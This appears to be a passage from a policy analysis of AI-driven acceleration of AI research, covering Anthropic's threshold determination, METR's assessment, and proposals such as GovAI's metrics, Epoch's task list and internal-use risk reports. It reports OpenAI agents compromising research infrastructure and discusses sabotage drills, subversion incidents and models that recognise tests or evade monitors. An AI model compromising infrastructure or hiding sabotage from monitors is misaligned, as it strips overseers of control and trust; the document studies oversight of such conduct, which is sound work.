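New measurements of finished models are unlikely to explain why Anthropic moved from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days. Its capability index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Even at twice that pace, the index would rise by only 0.6 points in eight days, and the company has treated a gap of 1.0 point as within the margin of error. A new forecast could have prompted the decision, as could METR's assessment, which appeared between the two amendments, or a lawyer's advice about what investors needed to know.

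### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists forecasts of a future model's metrics among the data it received from Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing forecasts, among other material. Outsiders can compare the observed trend with the threshold, at least roughly, but they have almost no way to test the trend Anthropic expects.

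It is also harder to tell how much of a future speed-up AI will have caused. For past progress, METR could use data on training compute to rule out faster compute growth as the explanation. For future models, both the compute and the progress are projections, and Anthropic is buying a lot of compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had $895.4 billion of compute commitments. In the third quarter, $5 billion of short-term compute turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a loss. Some of that capacity presumably serves customers. But if a good deal of it goes to research and training, the next models could improve faster partly because of the extra chips. Anthropic would then have to separate the effect of the chips from the effect of automation before the models exist.

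### What the determination requires

The main consequences in Anthropic's policy are possible outside review, two promises that depend on competitors, and a list of planned safety work. According to Zinner's account, Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, using adversarial tests and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its risk reports are to describe the progress and findings of this work.

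The plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs addresses a risk that Anthropic described to investors. As Claude does more of the research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people find them difficult to understand and control. That would also make it harder for Anthropic to measure its own acceleration.

It is less clear when the other provisions apply, because several refer to a model. Outside review, for example, can become compulsory only when a risk report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. The November determination rests on models that are unfinished or do not exist yet. On a narrow reading, Anthropic has met its threshold but has no model these provisions apply to. A broader reading would include its current models, because they are producing the acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it was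 still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow.

The deadlines are loose too. The policy's 30-day rule applies to models already in internal use, and a determination about future models does not clearly trigger it. The next periodic risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the August one. People other than investors could easily miss a warning that appears only in the risk section of a prospectus. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August report.

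### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had not reported crossing a threshold by October. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both critical capability levels (CCLs) for machine-learning research, automation and acceleration, as "CCL not reached". FutureSearch considered DeepMind well short of these levels and gave it roughly a 31% chance of reporting a crossing before the end of 2027.

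It is less clear whether OpenAI has reached the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. The company announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" and that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research. Neither statement is a designation under the framework, and OpenAI's description of the intern does not settle the question.

Anthropic's determination is therefore weak evidence that the company is ahead of the other two. Google DeepMind requires progress "substantially" faster than its historical rate but sets no number, and it has no evident equivalent of Anthropic's rule on expected progress, so two companies with the same pace and forecasts could reach different formal decisions.

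The difference matters for one of Anthropic's promises, which is to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model. Google DeepMind's finding of "not reached" is far from clear evidence of this, because it describes one model under a different standard, and OpenAI's statements about its own acceleration suggest the opposite. On the public evidence, the determination probably does not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

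### How well the argument fits

Anthropic's statements look different depending on whether they concern one model or the whole company:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 5 | Does not cross the threshold |
| 14 August | The company's progress up to 15 July | Significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Acceleration in line with current trends |
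| 2 November | The company | May imminently meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Does not meet the threshold, with uncertainty |
| 10 November | The company's progress and its future models | Meets the threshold |

The judgements about single models stayed negative throughout, while the judgement about the company went from "less than a factor of 2" to "met" in under three months. This is good evidence that assessing one model at a time can miss acceleration. On 9 November, Anthropic judged in its newest system card that its strongest public model did not meet the threshold. A week earlier, it had warned investors that the company might meet it very soon.

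Anthropic disclosed that its threshold had been met because it was selling shares. At both of the usual points for disclosure, the periodic report in August and the release in November, it had said the threshold was not met. The company might have announced the change soon anyway, since it had promised to publish more on acceleration. But a private company following the same policy could have waited for its next risk report, as late as February.

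The sequence gives less support to the idea that acceleration stays hidden until a designation. In August, 88 days before the filing, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster. At least one release assessment in the following weeks quantified the speed-up. Readers of these documents could have known that progress was accelerating, though not how close Anthropic thought it was to a doubling. The determination also doesn't show that a particular unreleased model was responsible for the doubling. Staff were using Model 2 heavily, but Anthropic has not attributed the doubling to it.

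The length of the delay depends on when the doubling happened. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, Anthropic took nearly 17 weeks to say so, and at double speed, AI research made almost eight months of ordinary progress in that time. If the doubling happened only at the end of October, when METR finished its work at the company, the delay was less than two weeks. If Anthropic is right that its current models had not yet shown a doubling, it made the designation early.

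## Proposals for shared measures and compulsory reporting, and what holds them back

Anthropic declared its threshold met using its own definition and data, and forecasts that outsiders cannot see. If OpenAI announced a doubling, nobody could tell whether the two companies meant the same thing. Several groups have proposed common measures, and others have proposed rules on what developers must report and to whom.

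Proposals for such measures predate the current acceleration. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson advised monitoring software progress, the part of AI progress that comes from better methods instead of more chips. In a March 2025 comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR recommended measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI.

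### GovAI's fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the most detailed list in March 2026. Their 14 metrics cover how much AI research is already done by AI, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people still understand and control the work. They grade each metric on how easy it would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

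| Metric | What to record | Ease / sensitivity | Weakness the authors admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research ability | Model scores on tasks such as replicating papers | High / low | Tests miss long, ambiguous projects |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Each group's results on the same tasks | Moderate / low to moderate | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Sabotage drills | Share of planted sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Low to moderate / low to moderate | A model acting on instructions may differ from one acting unprompted |
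| Misalignment tests | How often models cheat, deceive or sabotage in tests | High / low to moderate | Models increasingly recognise tests |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high / low to moderate | Many causes can produce the same gain |
| Staff surveys | Reported time savings for each kind of task | High / low | Answers are subjective |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to, for example, the decision to start a training run | Low to moderate / high | Staff may play down AI's part |
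| Researchers' time | Share of working time spent on each activity | Moderate / low to moderate | Software misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Faults in AI's work | Faults in sampled code and analyses, by level of human review | Low to moderate / moderate to high | Companies may define a fault differently |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to subvert research, with their severity | Low to moderate / moderate to high | Monitoring may miss many of them |
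| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high / moderate to high | Companies may hire more people even as AI does more |
| Use of compute | Computation for training, experiments, staff's agents and customers | Moderate to high / high | Companies sort their workloads differently |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High / moderate | Larger training runs also raise it |
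| AI permissions | What AI may do, and whose approval it needs | Moderate to high / moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Of the fourteen measures, only compute efficiency directly measures the pace of progress. Several others compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, or show how much work AI does. A company could report most of the fourteen accurately without revealing whether its pace of progress had doubled.

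#### Capital share, with invented numbers

As AI takes over work from people, a company should spend more of its research budget on compute and less on staff. Chan and colleagues define the metric as

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

where the total includes staff, compute and everything else. Finance departments already have these figures. The numbers below are invented, in billions of dollars.

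| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training and experiments | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Compute for agents that staff use | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Staff | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Other costs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Capital share | 60% | 73% |

Capital share rises by 13 percentage points, but it would still have reached 67% if spending on agents had stayed at $0.3 billion. More than half of the rise therefore comes from larger training runs and more experiments. Because the rise alone would overstate automation, Chan and colleagues suggest combining capital share with the breakdown of compute.

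The share also depends on prices. If chips had been a fifth cheaper in the second year, the share would have been 68%, even with the same agents doing the same work. If the company had valued its agents' tokens at what customers pay, as OpenAI did in its September figures, and that price were twice the cost, the share would have been 77%. Two companies could therefore report quite different shares for the same research unless they agreed on how to price their own models.

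Maheshwari and colleagues' guide to internal-use reporting suggests a narrower ratio, spending on the models used for research as a percentage of researchers' salaries. In the example, it rises from 10% to 86%. Larger training runs don't affect it, so it shows the change much more clearly, although it has the same problem with prices.

#### Researchers' time and subversion incidents

A company would measure how researchers spend their time by running software that sorts what is on their screens into activities, such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and reviewing its output. It would report the median and mean share of time for each activity. Chan and colleagues would count a shift from doing research to directing AI as strong evidence of automation. Staff may reasonably object to the tracking, and a change in company priorities can also shift how they spend their time.

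These data would also reduce the uncertainty in Kwa's estimate of uplift at Anthropic, which depends partly on how much of the day researchers still spend coding.

For each subversion incident, a company would record what the AI tried to do, what task it was working on, how much autonomy it had, how someone discovered the attempt, and how much damage it did or could have done. Someone would also have to judge whether the model was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

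A simple count of incidents would be hard to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monitors catch 12 incidents in a quarter with one million hours of agent work, and 30 in the next quarter with three million. The count has more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from 12 to 10 per million hours. Suppose also that sabotage drills show that the monitors caught 40% of planted attempts in the first quarter and 75% in the second. The estimated true counts are 30 and 40, so the estimated rate has fallen from 30 to about 13 per million hours. This correction assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may be wrong if a model is trying to avoid detection.

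#### Who would collect the figures

Developers would have to collect most of the data. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and capital share. Outside groups could estimate headcount and compute from public sources, and write survey questions and time-tracking software for every company to use.

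The paper acknowledges that many of the metrics are lagging indicators, so there may be little time left to act once they look worrying. Maheshwari and colleagues, however, think detailed reports on automation could be a leading indicator of faster progress. These views are compatible because a figure on automation describes work that AI has already taken over, while the models that result from that work may still be months away.

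### Epoch's list of research tasks

Companies need to agree on what AI research consists of before they can say what share of it AI does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a list of research tasks in June. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. The occupation in it closest to AI researcher includes tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which is so broad that it covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

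Epoch divides the work into six phases:

1. **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. **Build** code and datasets.
4. **Run** training and tests, and keep the hardware and the service to customers working.
5. **Analyse** experiments, models, their use after deployment, and outside research.
6. **Communicate** findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

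Each phase has subcategories, which together contain more than sixty tasks. The fourth phase, for example, has separate subcategories for monitoring runs, looking after large clusters of chips, and keeping models available to customers. Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It took particular care with decisions that call for research taste, such as whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well.

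Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. Suppose a training run goes wrong. If AI helps an engineer find the fault sooner but the engineer does most of the repair, the task would rate about 2. If AI finds the fault, restores the run and asks the engineer to approve the fix, the task would rate 4. Someone could repeat the ratings every few months and plot the share of tasks at 4 or above.

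Epoch calls this a first attempt and says that its ratings are subjective and that it may have missed tasks. Automated research may also not need every task on a list based on human work. AI systems might never have to write summary memos for each other, for instance, and could make progress in ways that human researchers don't. The share of human tasks that AI has automated could then level off while research kept getting faster.

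### What developers have adopted since March

Both OpenAI and Anthropic were using parts of Epoch's proposal within three months. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by the six phases, whereas Anthropic used the 0-to-5 scale for its R&D Automation Index but applied it to its own categories of work. If both published a rating for each of Epoch's tasks, outsiders could compare the two companies task by task.

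Developers have adopted GovAI's metrics much less systematically. Some of their reporting overlaps with the metrics but predates the paper, such as test scores and misalignment results. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's staff survey for Claude Opus 4.5 as evidence that such surveys are feasible. Anthropic has surveyed staff since then, but it has not regularly published results that use the same questions and comparable respondents.

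OpenAI has published a small part of the data that the compute metric calls for, covering the movement of GPUs between Astra and other models during August. It has also disclosed a serious incident of the kind that the subversion metric should count. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This disclosure is useful, but one incident isn't enough to track a rate over time.

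No developer appears to have published its capital share, a breakdown of how its researchers spend their time, or the rate of faults in AI's work at each level of review. The lack of capital share figures is the hardest to excuse, since Chan and colleagues rate the measure as easy to calculate and only moderately sensitive.

### Internal-use risk reports

Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in April 2026. It offers one report format to suit the California, New York and EU rules. A developer would work through three questions:

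1. **Is the internal system riskier than any the company has released?** It could be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If it isn't riskier, the company has only its basic legal duties.
2. **Does the last safety case still hold?** A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. If the new system or a serious incident has undermined the argument, the company sends the regulator an update within 14 days.
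3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the company files another, even if little has changed.

The quarterly report is a backstop for cases in which many small improvements add up to a large one. It would help close a gap in Anthropic's policy, under which a series of modest internal models might never trigger a separate analysis. The 14-day limit is also about half the 30 days that Anthropic allows itself after determining that an internal model poses much greater risks.

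The safety case covers whether a model or an employee would have the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. Research acceleration comes under means. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest evidence such as the share of software tasks in the company's own code that a model can complete, the compute spent on AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, and staff surveys. They took several of these indicators from GovAI's list. They admit that even the share of tasks is hard to define, because someone has to decide how to count tasks and how much human review autonomous work can include.

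Regulators would get as complete a report as reasonably possible, and the public would get a redacted summary. Information on defences against malicious employees would go in a confidential annex. The developer would also have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions.

Not every report needs every item, so a company could omit its evidence on research speed if it explained why. The guide uses the indicators to judge whether a model is dangerous, so even a full set would not give an estimate of acceleration. A regulator who wanted to know whether progress had doubled would have to work that out from the indicators or ask the company.

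### OpenAI's call for public tracking

In September, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It also promised to keep publishing on the subject voluntarily. This is the most direct call by a developer for such a requirement, but OpenAI didn't specify which figures companies would have to publish, how often, or what would happen if they failed to.

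OpenAI's earlier policy blueprint proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, and having it measure recursive self-improvement. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint's obligations have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, the blueprint requires comparable transparency reports, which companies can't write until someone has settled what they should measure.

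### Amodei's plan and evaluators inside developers

Anthropic's proposals became more demanding during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified outside evaluator publish a review. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei also wanted mandatory testing for risks from automated research. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with much the same access as employees.

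In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles are risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over how fast the most advanced AI develops. The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. Amodei describes the plan as an early outline and says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

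The waiting period would regulate when a company could start using a model for internal research, whether or not it planned a release. To enforce it, someone would have to judge whether a model is much stronger than the last and find out when staff first used it for research. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the rule counted them together. Enforcement would therefore require better measurements than developers now publish.

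GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, develops the idea of evaluators inside companies in more detail. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for evaluators to escalate concerns. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on its models. Outsiders who test only the final version of a model cannot observe those procedures and controls.

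GovAI recommends starting with at least three subjects: how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. Research speed is not one of them, so an embedded team could cover all three and publish every quarter without estimating acceleration, although it would be in a good position to estimate it.

### METR's proposal and its terms of access

METR has published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. That risk is a broader subject than research speed, but the two overlap because faster research leaves less time to understand each new model. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an outside report on acceleration.

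METR's publishing terms have improved. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of the October review of its misalignment section, though it made no redactions. For its November work, METR had the right to disclose redactions, but readers still can't check conclusions that rest on redacted evidence.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it would reveal about acceleration | To whom | How often |
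|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | How much work AI does, and gains in compute efficiency | Mainly the company, with some figures going to governments in confidence | Varies by metric |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Indicators of AI's contribution to research | Regulators, with a redacted summary for the public | Every quarter, and within 14 days if a safety case fails |
| OpenAI | Progress toward recursive self-improvement | The public | Not specified |
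| GovAI on embedded evaluators | Whatever evaluators find and may publish | Evaluators first, then the public | Continuous access, with reports at least quarterly |
| Amodei | Risk assessments, audits and evaluators' findings | Depends on the eventual law | Depends on the eventual law |
| METR's November assessment | An estimate of the pace and of AI's share in it | The public, after redactions | Once so far |

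Only METR's assessment estimates how much faster progress has become, and it has no regular schedule. The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues calls for a quarterly report but doesn't require such an estimate. It would be quite easy to add one to the report and have an embedded evaluator check it. It would be harder to decide how to calculate the estimate so that it is comparable across companies.

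### Obstacles to a common standard

#### The missing baseline

The ideal way to measure how much AI speeds up research would be to compare a company that uses AI with a similar one that doesn't. But no frontier developer now works without AI, and METR's second trial ran into trouble because even individual programmers refused to work without it. Capability trends could be used instead, though METR (2026) notes in a July paper that they lag behind the research and mix AI's contribution with those of people and training compute.

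The best reply is to compare each model with the one before it, as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, and then multiply the results. If one model makes a task 1.8 times faster and its successor makes it another 1.5 times faster (an invented figure), the task is now 2.7 times faster overall. Errors multiply too, and tasks that suit one generation of models may be trivial for the next. But a company that starts such a series now will at least have a fixed baseline in two years.

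Public records offer another baseline because they predate much help from AI. METR's *Notes* lists an August study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of the rate of public discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. An earlier note separates the contributions of people and agents to the nanoGPT contest. Researchers can use these records without any developer's permission. But companies probably keep their most valuable discoveries about training secret, so a flat public trend wouldn't rule out acceleration inside them.

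#### Bottlenecks that move

Any measure that weights tasks by the time people spend on them will shift as AI takes over tasks, because the weights change. Suppose researchers spend 50% of their time coding, 30% analysing results and 20% choosing what to do next. AI then takes the lead in coding, and the shares become 15%, 50% and 35%. AI leads 50% of the work by the old weights but only 15% by the new ones.

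Statisticians have the same problem with price indexes when people change what they buy, and one solution is to publish the result with both the old and the new weights. The old weights show how much of the former job AI has taken over, and the new ones show how much of today's job people still do.

This doesn't fully answer a more troubling point by Chan and colleagues. AI could automate nearly every task while people remained the bottleneck on one, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that last task might then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measured share. Developers should therefore publish results for individual tasks as well as the total, especially for tasks that people still lead. For the same reason, the share of high-level planning in the output of OpenAI's agents is worth tracking, even though OpenAI found it to be very small.

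#### Different definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic define a successful task differently and set different thresholds for research acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that comparisons between companies could mislead until companies follow a standard protocol. They suggest that companies hire an outside organisation to run the same survey at each company.

AI safety already has a common standard, STREAM, for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Maheshwari and colleagues want regulators or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum to write similar templates for reporting internal use. Epoch's taxonomy could be the basis for the part on research.

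Some people worry about standardising too soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks the evidence itself should be public, so that people can develop standards from it. She is writing about loss of control, but the argument also applies to acceleration, where METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on reasonable choices of method. A common template would still help if companies published the underlying data with it, but a single official number without that data could give false confidence.

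#### Commercial secrets

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could help rivals, and the same reason would apply to detailed public reports from any developer. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August, notes that much of the best information on research automation stays inside companies. According to Cotra's *total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators such as METR must, under current norms, justify in advance how each piece of information they want to publish is closely connected to misalignment. This is particularly awkward for evidence about research speed, much of which concerns ordinary algorithms and budgets.

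Chan and colleagues propose sharing sensitive figures only with governments, or publishing combined figures for the industry. Combined figures protect companies but can hide a sharp acceleration at one of them. If three developers' progress had sped up by factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0 (invented figures), the average of about 1.4 would not show that one had doubled its pace. Confidential reports on each company avoid this problem, but the public then has to rely on officials to act on them.

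Companies can also publish rates of change and keep the absolute amounts private. OpenAI did so when it reported that GPU use by Astra-class models had fallen by 59.2% in a week, that use by other models had risen by 17.2%, and that the rise had made up for about 85% of the fall. It didn't say how many GPUs were involved, but the three percentages together imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in those workloads. This was probably harmless, but it shows that percentages can be informative and that a company has to consider what rivals could work out by combining them.

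#### Developers measuring themselves

Developers hold the data, choose how to measure automation and have a stake in the result. A company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, as Chan and colleagues point out, or overstate it to impress customers and investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei, whose company was winning the AI race, was proposing rules for it.

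Embedded evaluators are the best available answer, because they can question staff and look at the original records instead of a prepared summary. But they are not fully independent if the company can end the arrangement or remove their evidence. A law could guarantee them access and a right to publish, which is a good reason to prefer Amodei's legislative plan to the voluntary version. The evaluators would also need funding that doesn't depend on the company they assess, and Anthropic's June framework asks governments and industry to make sure qualified evaluators have it.

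#### The lack of a legal requirement

Existing rules in California, New York and the EU require companies to report on risks from internal use, but none requires a common figure for research acceleration. Congress doesn't seem close to requiring one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

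Regulators could make some progress without a new law. The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to assess a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and to describe how they use a model to develop other models. California and New York expect reports on internal use about every three months. Officials in all three places could publish a shared template with a line for a company's estimate of the pace of progress, the uncertainty in that estimate and the method used. Companies could leave that line blank until a legislature made it compulsory, but those that filled it in would give lawmakers data on which measures work.
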